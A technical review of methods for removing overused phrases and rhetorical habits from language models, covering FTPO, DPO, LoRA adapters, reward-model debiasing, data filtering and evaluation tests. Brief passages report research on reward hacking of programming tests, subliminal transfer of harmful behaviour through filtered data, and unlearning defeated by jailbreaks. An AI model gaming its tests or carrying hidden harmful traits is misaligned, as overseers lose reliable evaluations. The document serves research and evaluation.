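| Original model | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 0.590 |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 | 0.559 |
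| FTPO, 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 | 0.565 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 | 0.592 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 | 0.541 |
| DPO, 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 | 0.549 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 | 0.571 |

FTPO suppressed 83% to 92% of the listed patterns and kept writing quality within about a point of the original. DPO suppressed 81% to 82% and lowered writing quality by 5 to 13 points. (The paper's text gives 6 to 15, which doesn't match its scores.) DPO did even worse on the long stories, where its score fell by nearly half with the longest list.

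The comparison is somewhat unfair to DPO, though, because these runs all used a *β* of 0.1. When Paech and colleagues raised *β* to 1 in a separate test with 1,000 patterns, DPO's loss of quality fell below 1%, but it suppressed only 74.7% of the patterns, against 94.4% for FTPO. At the settings they tried, DPO either damaged the writing or left many more of the phrases in place, and FTPO was better in both cases.

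FTPO also has side effects. With 2,000 patterns, the MMLU score fell from 0.590 to 0.559, or about 3 more wrong answers per 100 questions. If Paech and colleagues used the full test of some 14,000 questions, chance would rarely produce a gap much above one percentage point. The drop disappeared with 8,000 patterns, which is odd because a longer list should do more harm. DPO also scored lowest on MMLU with the 2,000-pattern list, which suggests that something in that set of examples was responsible. Even so, a developer who bans words for style should check what the model knows afterwards.

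The method also worked well on Mistral-Small-3.2, where it suppressed 89.5% of 1,000 patterns and slightly raised the quality score. Llama-3.3-70B was more fragile and tended to become repetitive during training, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer, and suppression fell to 66.4%.

### What FTPO changes

The output layer consists of the stored lists *w*ᵢ that a model compares with *h* to get its logits. If training changes only those lists, then for any given text *h* stays exactly the same, and each token's logit changes by

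$$\Delta z_i = \Delta w_i \cdot h$$

This is a logit bias that varies with the context. The trained Llama therefore processes the story so far just as it did before, including whatever made the listed phrase a likely continuation. Even so, two thirds of the listed phrases disappeared.

In gemma-3-12b, Paech and colleagues also trained the last five layers. They used a LoRA adapter, a small trainable addition to a frozen model. In the published settings for the 2,000-pattern run, it changed the neurons in those layers but not the attention heads. The earlier layers stayed frozen, so they still produce the same activations for the same text. If the tendency to use a stock phrase forms in the earlier layers, it is still there. Paech and colleagues didn't examine the trained model's internals, so nobody knows whether it forms there. Toxic neurons survived DPO, so it is plausible that much of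 the old mechanism remains here too.

The trained model can still produce the phrases. Paech and colleagues asked for short stories that used a listed phrase exactly three times, and report that their methods allow the phrases when the prompt calls for them. This gives developers an advantage over a fixed ban, since a user who wants an essay on tapestry can still get one. It also means that FTPO changed when the model uses these phrases without removing its ability to produce them.

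### Whether new phrases take over

The suppression figures count only listed patterns, so they can't show what the model wrote instead. Paech and colleagues report no test that directly measures this substitute wording, but three details are relevant to it.

Lexical diversity stayed between 95% and 101% of the original, so the model didn't just reuse a few replacements. A model could still swap one cliché for several others without lowering that score.

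They also compared the FTPO-trained model's profile of overused words and phrases with those of other models and human authors. Its profile was closer to the human authors' than any other model's was. That is encouraging, because the profile includes phrases that weren't on the original list. But every profile has the same number of entries, however mild or extreme the overuse, so the comparison can't show whether the phrases the model now overuses are less overused than the old ones were.

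According to a comment in the settings file for Paech and colleagues' software, extra rounds of profiling can catch overused phrases that emerge after the first ban. They evidently expected new phrases to replace some of the banned ones, yet for the 2,000-pattern run they set the later rounds to add no phrases.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports an outside test of an FTPO-trained version of Gemma 3 27B, in which the training suppressed the listed names but new ones grew more common. When the researchers also gave this version a prompt that banned its 20 most frequent names, "Fitzwilliam" became its top name, with 51 appearances. That result comes from the prompt and the training together, not from FTPO alone.

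The same test covered stock sentence openings. The FTPO-trained version used its most common openings about half as much as the ordinary version in English, but the dominant opening in Spanish was unchanged. If training had weakened a general tendency to use stock openings, some of the improvement should have carried over to Spanish. The result better fits a change tied to particular English wording, although one model in two languages is weak evidence.

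Training a model on some tokens can change the probabilities of others. *TLPO* (2026) describes a token-level method for models that slip into a language the user didn't ask for. In one experiment, the researchers used 100 prompts and adjusted only the eight most likely tokens at each point, three of which would have led into the wrong language. The probabilities of other wrong-language tokens also fell, even though the training had left those tokens out.

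FTPO's design makes this kind of spread, in which suppressing "shimmer" also makes "glimmer" rarer, less likely. The third part of the loss holds every token outside the example at its old logit, so the logit of "glimmer" stays the same while that of "shimmer" falls. This constraint protects the model's other abilities, but it may also protect the synonyms of a banned word. If "glimmer" is one of the chosen alternatives, FTPO makes it more likely.

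### Boggia's adapters for the stock contrast

FTPO has mostly been used on words and short phrases. The settings for the gemma run included search patterns for "not X, but Y", but Paech and colleagues left them off. They describe such constructions as difficult to unlearn after training. Boggia used LoRA adapters to try to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct out of using these constructions in Italian.

A LoRA adapter adds the product of two small matrices, *B* and *A*, to a weight matrix *W*:

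$$W_\alpha = W + \alpha BA$$

Only *B* and *A* change in training. If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. An adapter of rank 32, in which *B* has 32 columns and *A* has 32 rows, contains only 256,000. The developer can remove the adapter by setting *α* to 0, or apply part of it by choosing a value between 0 and 1.

Boggia built pairs of texts, one using the contrast and the other saying much the same thing plainly. In his example, "I am not a consultant. I am an architect of change" becomes "I work as a consultant, with a focus on organisational change". He first trained an adapter with DPO on 570 pairs. The adapter learned to rank the training pairs correctly, but on new prompts the density of contrasts rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words.

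The rise may be noise. Boggia measured the model without an active adapter three times, on prompt sets that differed somewhat, and got 60.3, 75.4 and 61.4. The increase of 8.6 is smaller than the spread among those figures, so the safer conclusion is that DPO didn't help.

One possible reason is the DPO loss, which decreases whenever the probability of the rejected response falls by a larger factor than that of the preferred one. Both can therefore become less likely, and the model may then write something else that contains just as many contrasts. *TAB-PO* (2026) analyses a failure of this kind, in which DPO makes the preferred tokens less likely when the two responses are very similar. Boggia's pairs were similar by design, but *TAB-PO* concerns structured outputs such as database-style records, so whether the same thing happened here is a guess.

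For his second attempt, Boggia dropped the comparisons and used SFT, training the model to imitate the plain versions from 797 pairs over three passes. The density fell 98%, from 75.4 to 1.7. He concludes that SFT works where DPO alone fails. However, he also gave the SFT adapter more data and twice the rank (32 instead of 16), so the training method isn't the only difference. A reduction this large is still hard to explain by those changes alone or by chance.

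SFT also gives the model more to learn from than a penalty at one token does. A plain rewrite shows it a whole passage that makes the point without the contrast, while an FTPO example would lower the score of the word that opens the contrast without showing how to continue. This may be why the habit fell so far, though Boggia's detector would miss the contrast if the model had switched to a form the detector doesn't search for.

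At full strength the adapter overshoots, because 1.7 is far below the human rates that Boggia uses for Italian. He therefore tried five values of *α*, with two prompts per genre and six texts per prompt:

| Genre | *α* = 0 | *α* = 0.25 | *α* = 0.5 | *α* = 0.75 | *α* = 1 | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 51.3 | 38.2 | 37.5 | 12.3 | 0.0 | about 12 |
| Oratory | 64.5 | 33.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | about 14 |
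| Promotional | 68.5 | 96.0 | 32.7 | 7.7 | 14.1 | – |
| All three | 61.4 | 55.9 | 23.4 | 6.7 | 4.7 | – |

The overall density falls steadily as the adapter's setting increases, so the adapter can be used to control it, but no single setting suits every genre. Argument comes close to the human rate at 0.75, while oratory reaches zero well before that. Boggia estimates that oratory would need a setting of about 0.4.

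In promotional text, applying the adapter at a quarter of its strength raised the density of contrasts from 68.5 to 96.0. Boggia suggests that a partial adapter can disturb a genre before correcting it. This is possible because the change in the weights is proportional to *α*, but its effect on the text isn't, since each layer works on the altered output of the one before. But the sample is small. If the texts averaged 200 words, the two figures would represent about 16 and 23 contrasts, a difference that could easily be chance. The exact settings that match the human rates are uncertain for the same reason, and those rates come from one Italian author for argument and a small set of speeches for oratory.

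Boggia also didn't measure whether the adapter changes the meaning of the model's output, which he names as the main risk of such an adapter. He recommends checking factual accuracy and having people judge whether each text suits its purpose, but he reports only the density of contrasts. He read the outputs and found them coherent and on topic. Speeches and promotional copy are easy tests, however, because few of their contrasts correct anything. A harder test would be answering a user who blames the processor for a disk fault, because a good answer has to reject that explanation before giving the correct one.

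## Correcting the rewards and data behind a habit

An adapter can remove the stock contrast from one model, but it leaves the rewards and data behind the habit unchanged. To keep the habit out of later models, the developer can change the reward, the preference data behind it, or the SFT examples. If some of the flaw remains in the training data, the developer can also change the training method so that the model learns less of it.

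### Changing the reward

The most direct correction is to delete the reward that favours the habit, as OpenAI did in the goblin case. This works only when the developer can do without that reward. A general reward model that gives extra points for a phrase also scores accuracy, clarity and tone, so the developer has to remove only the extra points.

The simplest way is to subtract them:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g\,\phi(x,y)$$

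Here *r* is the score for response *y* to prompt *x*, *φ* counts the uses of the habit, and *g* is an estimate of how many points each use adds. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several formatting biases by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold-text markers. A developer could count stock contrasts the same way.

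The result depends heavily on *g*. Suppose each contrast adds 0.3 points and *β*, the setting that holds the model to its earlier behaviour, is 0.1. In ideal preference tuning, one extra contrast would then make a response about 20 times as likely as it was before, relative to an equally good response without it. Subtracting 0.3 points per contrast cancels this effect. If the developer overestimates *g* and subtracts 0.5, each contrast lowers the score by 0.2 points and makes the response about one-seventh as likely, even if the contrast corrects a real mistake.

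Developers seem to have overcorrected for length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on maths problems. Each problem had a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer nearly three times as long. Padding should not change how often a reward model scores the correct answer above the incorrect one. An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can create the opposite bias.

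Their own correction works on the reward model's activations, so it doesn't need a formula that relates length to reward. They average the final-layer activations for padded correct answers, subtract the average for concise ones and scale the difference to a length of 1. This gives a direction *p*, which they remove from every activation before the model computes its score:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

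The correction narrowed the gap between padded and concise answers, whether the reward models favored padding or concision, without lowering accuracy on the concise ones. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Applying the correction to hedging, by removing a direction for it, reduced this drop in all five models.

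Removing a direction worked much less well for two other biases, sycophancy and a tendency to score responses by how closely they resembled the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues suggest that such biases depend on context and are tangled up with real signs of quality. They didn't test a rhetorical construction, but idle contrasts may be hard to remove for the same reason, since only context distinguishes them from useful ones.

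*SteerRM* (2026) instead uses sparse autoencoders to find features that respond to presentation, and switches them off. This raised accuracy on the hard part of a benchmark by an average of 7.3 percentage points across six reward models. Both methods take little compute because they don't change the reward model's weights. But these figures only measure how reward models score existing texts, and a developer needs to know what a language model will write after training on the corrected scores.

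### What a model learns from a corrected reward

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, went on to train a language model. They used reinforcement learning on a small Llama model with one of the newer reward models, and subtracted up to 8 points for every 100 tokens in a response. They trained four copies at each of three penalty strengths, including zero:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
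|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well that confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty made responses shorter, as intended, but it also made the model more confident and much less accurate. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. The penalty didn't affect accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage.

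Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. The reward model still gives higher scores to other features that correlate with length, so training promotes those features once length is penalised. The effect resembles the substitute wording that appears under a ban, but it happens during training and can affect more than wording.

However, the experiment doesn't fully establish that explanation. Hedges take up tokens, so a length penalty might remove them even if the reward model gave confident and hedged answers the same score. Repeating the training with the length penalty as the only reward would show how much of the effect depends on the reward model.

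It is also hard to predict which feature will take over. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, which suggests a length penalty could encourage flattery. Yet in the training runs, the penalty didn't significantly change how often the model gave in to a user.

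A correction can also succeed on average but fail in the comparisons used for training. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method for removing length bias. When they pooled responses to all prompts, it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But this kind of reinforcement learning compares responses to the same prompt. In those comparisons, the four newest reward models now gave longer responses lower scores, and length influenced three of them more than it had before the correction.

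The same could happen with a stock contrast. If speeches tend to score highly and also contain many contrasts, the pooled correlation will partly reflect the genre. Subtracting the whole correlation would penalise contrasts too heavily when the model compares two versions of the same speech.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't, in general, show whether a bias is gone or has moved, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The outcome also depends on which language model the developer then trains. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on reducing such biases reported enough to tell which had happened. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting.

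If the reward model scores emphatic prose highly, a language model penalised for writing "not X, but Y" may learn to use more rhetorical questions or grander adjectives instead. To remove the incentive for emphasis, the developer has to change what the reward model learned from its data.

### Changing the preference data

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, traced several stylistic biases to the judgements in a widely used preference dataset. When only one of two responses used a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and the equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%.

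Reward models trained on these data exaggerated some of the preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues built test pairs that differed mainly in one of five features: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. The reward models tended to choose the version with more of the feature (average correlation +0.36), while people slightly preferred the version with less (average correlation −0.12).

To correct this, they added new examples to the preference data:

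1. They took a pair in which neither response had the unwanted feature.
2. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response so that it did.
3. They trained the reward model further to score the preferred response above the rewritten one.

After the change, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on 32.5% of the test pairs, down from 39.4%. The gap between how often reward models and people chose the response with more of the feature fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0. Scores on a general test of reward models stayed about the same.

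Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. It fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection, because the reward models hadn't originally favoured structure or sycophancy more than people did. With 100 test pairs per feature, increases this small could also be partly due to chance. Either way, a developer should measure a bias before training against it.

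For the stock contrast, the new examples would be responses with needless contrasts added, labelled as rejected. The data would also need pairs in which the preferred response contains a useful contrast. Without them, the reward model might learn to penalise the construction everywhere.

Changing preference data takes more work than editing a reward model's activations, because the developer has to create the examples, check them against human judgements, retrain the reward model and then repeat the language model's preference tuning. Bharadwaj and colleagues stopped after retraining the reward model, so they didn't test whether a language model tuned with it would use less jargon.

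Boggia proposes adding pairs of emphatic and plain responses to the main preference-tuning stage. He argues that this treats the cause, but notes that it changes the released model, so the correction can't be removed later the way an adapter can. He hasn't tried it at that scale, and a small adapter he trained on such pairs with DPO failed to reduce the contrast.

### Filtering and rewriting SFT examples

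The model imitates its SFT examples directly, so a developer who finds the habit there can delete or rewrite the examples that contain it. The easiest filter is a word search, which is fast enough for millions of examples but also removes examples that use the words legitimately and misses the habit when it is worded differently.

A filter can instead check how the words are used. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether anyone had suggested X, or would be likely to believe it, in each "not X but Y" contrast. It also decides whether each mention of a goblin is relevant to the subject or only decoration.

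Such a filter has to call a model for each example, and the judgement is difficult. Boggia's two annotators agreed only modestly on whether a sentence corrected anything, so a developer can't assume that a model's labels are right. A word search with loose patterns can reduce the number of calls by picking out candidates for the model to judge, but it will miss forms that nobody thought to include.

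Deleting an example also loses everything else in it. An otherwise excellent explanation of a tax rule may contain one needless contrast. A content-matched rewrite keeps the explanation and changes only the sentence with the contrast. If the developer rewrites many examples this way, the model will still learn about tax from the SFT data but will no longer learn the habit from it.

Boggia trained his successful adapter on rewrites of this kind, filtered for similarity of meaning. He warns that the usual automatic measure, which compares lists of numbers representing the two texts, is poor at detecting small changes in meaning. Wu and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which models shifted writers' intended meaning even when told only to correct grammar. People therefore need to check at least a sample of the rewrites.

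The rewriting model has its own verbal habits. If it replaces "not X, but Y" with "Y rather than X", SFT will teach the new model that form instead. Before training on the rewrites, the developer should compare them with human text to find any new constructions they overuse.

Boggia also suggests removing whole groups of promotional and formulaic examples from the SFT data. Developers would then have to judge fewer individual sentences, but they would lose examples that teach the model to write promotional copy for people who want it. Like any change to the data, the removal has no effect until the next training run, so the developer may wait a long time to learn whether it worked.

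SFT on style can also make a model less accurate. Wu and colleagues cite Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on consequential tasks, although their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

### When the filtered data still carry the habit

Filtering may also fail when a model wrote the data. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can pick up a trait from another model's text even when the text contains no reference to that trait.

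Researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

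In another experiment, the model that wrote the numbers had learned to give harmful answers. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but a copy trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions.

This depends on the two models sharing a base model. The reason is easiest to see for one small training step. Suppose the model that writes the data, the teacher, started from the same weights as the student, and its trait comes from a small change Δ to those weights. Let *J* record how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one step of size *η* to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

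$$(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta)\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the prompts are about. Imitating the teacher's numbers moves the student towards the teacher's weights, so the student can also acquire the teacher's preference for owls. If the two models have different base weights, Δ doesn't have the same meaning in the student. In the experiments, the effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models.

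This could have limited how well OpenAI's word filter worked against the goblins. If an earlier model with the habit wrote some of the SFT examples, and the new model was trained from the same base model, the examples left after deleting every one that mentions a creature might still weakly train the new model towards the habit. A filter that looked for the move instead of particular words would have the same problem, because the remaining examples would contain nothing it could detect.

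This is not necessarily how goblins or stock contrasts usually spread. Cloud and colleagues tested traits such as a model's favourite animal and trained only on one teacher's outputs, whereas a real SFT dataset comes from many sources. A habit seems more likely to return because the model imitates examples that the filter missed. The hidden route also appears fragile. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

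A simple precaution is to have a model with a different base write or rewrite the examples, although that model may bring visible habits of its own. Another is to use a copy of the same model saved before the habit developed. To test whether the habit still passes on after filtering, the developer could train one model on filtered examples from a teacher with the habit and another on examples from a teacher without it, then compare how often each uses the phrase.

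### Training on data that still contain the habit

When a dataset is too useful to discard and too large to rewrite, a developer can still change the training conditions so that the model learns less of the habit from it.

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) do this with directions in the model's activations. To find the direction for a trait, they prompt a model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and subtract the average activations in the second case from those in the first. They test the method mainly on malice, sycophancy and making up facts, in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

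The resulting direction *v*, scaled to a length of 1, can help find the training examples likely to increase the trait. For each prompt *x*ᵢ, the method compares the response in the training data, *y*ᵢ, with the response the model would have written anyway, *ŷ*ᵢ:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h(x_i,y_i)-h(x_i,\hat y_i)\big)\cdot v$$

where *h* is the average activation over a response and *N* is the number of examples. A high value means that the data would pull the model towards the trait. Chen and colleagues found that the measure predicted which datasets would do so, and that it caught some individual examples that a language model had missed when filtering for the trait.

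They also add the unwanted trait's direction to the activations while the model trains, then stop adding it when the model goes into use. Because the added direction already makes the unwanted responses likely, training doesn't need to change the weights as much to produce them. This limited the growth of the trait and did less harm to general knowledge than subtracting the direction from the finished model.

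The developer needs access to the model's activations and a direction in them that separates needless contrasts from useful ones. Chen and colleagues tested broad traits, so it is unclear whether the method works for a habit as narrow as overusing a favourite word.

Inoculation prompting gets a similar effect by requesting the unwanted trait in the training prompts and leaving the request out when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on responses that were all in Spanish and all in capitals. When the training prompts said "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was gone.

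Training pushes a token's logit up in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. If an SFT example begins a needless contrast with "not" where the model gives that word a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99. If an instruction to use needless contrasts raises the probability to 0.8, the push falls to 0.2. The rest of the response still trains the model normally.

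This explains why the instruction has to bring out the unwanted behaviour before training begins. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training generally prevented more of it afterwards. A developer can therefore compare several instructions with little compute and train with the one that brings out the behaviour most strongly.

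Inoculation prompting takes almost no extra work, but the model may still show the habit when a prompt resembles the training instruction. The developer also has to know about the habit in advance. If the instruction appears on examples that don't contain the habit, the model may learn to ignore the instruction.

Reinforcement learning is a harder case for inoculation because the instruction affects what the model writes during training. If it asks for goblins, the model will produce more of them, and a reward that favours goblins will have more to reinforce. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) told a model during training that exploiting flaws in its programming tests was acceptable. The model still learned to exploit them, but this no longer led to the wider misbehaviour that appeared without the instruction.

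OpenAI's Nerdy personality was nearly an accidental version of this experiment, except that its prompt asked for playfulness and not for creatures. Goblins may therefore have remained unlikely under the prompt, and training may have pushed the model strongly toward them, which would help explain why they spread to conversations without the prompt. OpenAI could test this by training two copies of the model with the Nerdy reward, one with the original prompt and one with a prompt that also asks for goblins, and counting how often each mentions goblins without either prompt.

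## Testing whether the habit is gone

After changing a reward, a dataset or a model's weights, a developer needs to know whether the habit has gone or only its best-known wording. A count of the listed phrases can't settle this, because it may be equally low in both cases. She can run six tests, starting with the cheapest:

| Test | Warning sign | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Count the listed wording | It is still well above the human rate | The method has failed even on its own list |
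| Count the whole construction, using a detector or judge that played no part in the training | It falls much less than the listed wording | Other wording has taken over |
| Try new genres, languages and long conversations | The habit appears in some of them | The model avoids it only in contexts like those in training |
| Remove the instruction or filter | The habit returns at once | The model itself hasn't changed |
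| Fine-tune briefly on unrelated text and count again | The habit returns | The disposition probably survived in the weights |
| Check quality, diversity and meaning | Any of them gets worse | The method removed more than the habit |

Each test also needs a result from the original model on the same prompts, because a low count is little evidence of a change if the original model's count was just as low.

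### Listed wording and the whole construction

In an invented example, a developer trains a model to avoid the commonest forms of the stock contrast. She then counts those forms and all the others, per 10,000 words:

| Wording | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed forms | 40 | 2 | −38 |
| Unlisted forms | 20 | 53 | +33 |
| Whole construction | 60 | 55 | −5 |

The listed forms have fallen by 95%, but the whole construction has fallen by only 8%. If *L* is the rate of the listed forms and *U* the rate of the unlisted ones, the share of the apparent gain that was displaced is

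$$D = \frac{U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}}}{L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}} = \frac{33}{38} \approx 87\%$$

A value near zero means that the listed forms disappeared without replacement, and a value near 100% means that unlisted forms fully replaced them. The calculation can't show that the penalty caused the rise in unlisted forms, which would require a comparison with a second copy of the model trained without the penalty.

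*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* applies a similar idea to names, without needing a list of substitutes in advance. It measures the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name. If *N* is the number of characters and *c*ᵢ the number with name *i*, that chance is

$$SR = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The sum has a known part, from names that made up at least 2% of the characters in the model's original output, and an emergent part, from all other names. Suppose four of ten characters are called Elara and the others all have different names. The chance that two characters picked at random share a name is 12/90, or about 13%. If the model responds to a ban on Elara by calling all four Hemlock, the known part falls to zero and the emergent part rises to 13%, so the ban has not lowered the total. In tests on 20 models, fixed lists of banned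 names lowered the known part and raised the emergent part.

This works because a program can recognise a name it has never seen. Recognising new forms of the stock contrast takes a judge, which should not be the one that supplied the training signal. If the same search patterns choose the training examples and score the result, the model can learn forms that the patterns miss and still score very well.

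Research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, has an example of this problem. Eldan and Russinovich trained a version of Llama 2 to forget Harry Potter by fine-tuning it on text in which generic terms replaced the books' own. They had GPT-4 check the model's continuations for references to the books, and its score was 77% lower than the original model's. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) suspected that this measure favored the method, because the training had taught the model to avoid the vocabulary that the measure looked for. They instead wrote 1,239 trivia questions about the books. The gap between the models was much smaller when the models had to choose between two answers, and the fine-tuned model did better than the original on short-answer questions.

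Famous markers are also a poor choice for this test because a model may already use them no more than people do. A developer who tested a correction only on such markers might then see no change. *SlopBench* (2026) scores models on sixteen kinds of familiar wording, including "delve", "tapestry" and offers to "circle back". A score of 0 means that a model uses the wording no more than people do, and 100 usually means that it uses the wording at least three times as much. Six of the sixteen had a median score of 0 in every genre where the benchmark scored them, and nearly all the other medians were at one extreme or the other.

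### How much text to collect

When a habit should almost never appear, as with goblins in camera advice, the developer may find no cases at all in her sample. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent responses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

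If a test finds no cases of the habit in 300 responses, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. On a service that sends a million replies a day, that would be 10,000 replies with the habit each day. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires 3,000 responses without a case.

The responses have to be independent and resemble real use. She learns less from 30 answers to each of ten prompts than from 300 answers to different prompts, because a prompt that never calls for a metaphor will produce no goblins however often she repeats it. The limit also doubles, to about 2%, if her detector finds only half of the real cases, as Boggia's Italian detector did.

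For a habit with a target above zero, she has to compare two rates. If she collected 100,000 words from each version of the model in the example, she would count 600 contrasts before and 550 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even if contrasts occurred independently, she would need about 360,000 words from each version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 55 per 10,000 words. The displaced share is easier to estimate. With 100,000 words from each version, its 95% range would be roughly 70% to just over 100%, enough to conclude that most of the gain was displaced.

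### New genres, languages and long conversations

A model may learn to avoid a phrase only in the kind of text it was trained on. Paech and colleagues checked for this with 96 writing prompts from a different collection and found a similar pattern of suppression, though with more uncertainty. Those prompts still asked for creative writing, so the test doesn't show whether the model would avoid the same phrases in a business email. A developer should test genres that were left out of the training and compare how often the model uses a phrase in each genre with how often people do.

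She should report the worst result as well as the average. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) does this for five unlearning methods. It tests each with a range of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's training, and records the highest accuracy any of them achieves on the supposedly removed knowledge. For a verbal habit, the equivalent is the genre or language with the greatest remaining excess. The worst of many small samples will look bad partly by chance, so she should confirm it with fresh prompts.

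Testing in another language requires the original model to be competent in that language. Lynch and colleagues translated their Harry Potter prompts into Spanish and Russian, and the model altered to forget Harry Potter still scored below the original. But the original did so poorly in both languages that this is only limited evidence that the forgetting carried over.

Long conversations need a separate test because one contrast can make the next more likely. The developer can count the contrasts in each turn, so that an average doesn't hide an increase late in the conversation. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) is an early example of similar testing in unlearning research.

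A user can also bring the habit into the conversation by pasting in text that contains it. When Lynch and colleagues put the opening lines of the first Harry Potter book or a summary of the series in the context, the altered model produced more Harry Potter material that wasn't in the prompt. A developer could test for this by pasting in a paragraph full of stock contrasts and then asking about something else. Any model may copy some of the style, so the best comparison would be a model that never had the habit.

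### Removing the instruction or filter

If the habit returns as soon as the developer switches off a filter, the filter was only suppressing it. This is certain to happen with the Antislop sampler, because the sampler doesn't change the model's weights. The test is more useful for a product that combines several measures, such as a retrained model with a system prompt that also prohibits the phrase. The developer can test the original and retrained models, each with and without the prompt. If the retrained model is no better than the original when neither has the prompt, the training hasn't improved the model's default behaviour.

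A method can get excellent results without changing the model. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes a method where the model writes a story with name placeholders, then proposes several sets of names. A program chooses among the sets, favouring names that were rare in both the model's original output and the current batch of stories. This lowered the average chance of two characters sharing a name from 7.3% to 0.4%, with no known names repeated. The method passes both counting tests, but without the program the model would presumably go back to overusing the same names.

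A retrained model should also do better than the original model does when simply told to avoid the habit. Lynch and colleagues told the original Llama 2 to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter, which lowered its score on the measure of book references, but by less than retraining did. For the stock contrast, a one-line instruction is hard to beat, since Boggia's cut the rate in Italian speeches by 72%.

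### Asking for the banned phrase

A good correction should change how often the model uses the phrase unprompted, but leave it able to use the phrase when someone asks for it. A teacher may want a paragraph of clichés for students to edit, and a novelist may want a character who talks like a chatbot.

Paech and colleagues tested a soft ban on listed phrases by asking for stories that used one of the phrases three times. They found the best balance at a strength of 0.4, where the sampler suppressed 90% of the listed patterns in ordinary writing but fully allowed them when the prompt asked for them.

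At that strength, the sampler divides the probability of the phrase's first token by 10,000. The phrase can still appear because, when a user has quoted it and asked for it three times, the model has almost no plausible alternative there. An indirect request is a harder test. In the earlier example of an essay on tapestry weaving, a strength of 0.4 would make "Mural" about five times as likely as "Tapestry". A developer should therefore also test requests that need the word without quoting it.

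Passing this test doesn't show that anyone has corrected the cause, because the soft ban passes without changing the model's weights. A model trained with a corrected reward could also pass. Failing is more informative, because it shows that the method blocks the phrase even when it is wanted.

### Fine-tuning on unrelated text

To test whether further training has only masked a habit, the developer can briefly fine-tune the model on text unrelated to the habit. If the habit comes back, the model must have kept much of what produced it, because the new text can't have taught it. Removing a filter can't reveal a habit masked this way, because the masking is in the weights.

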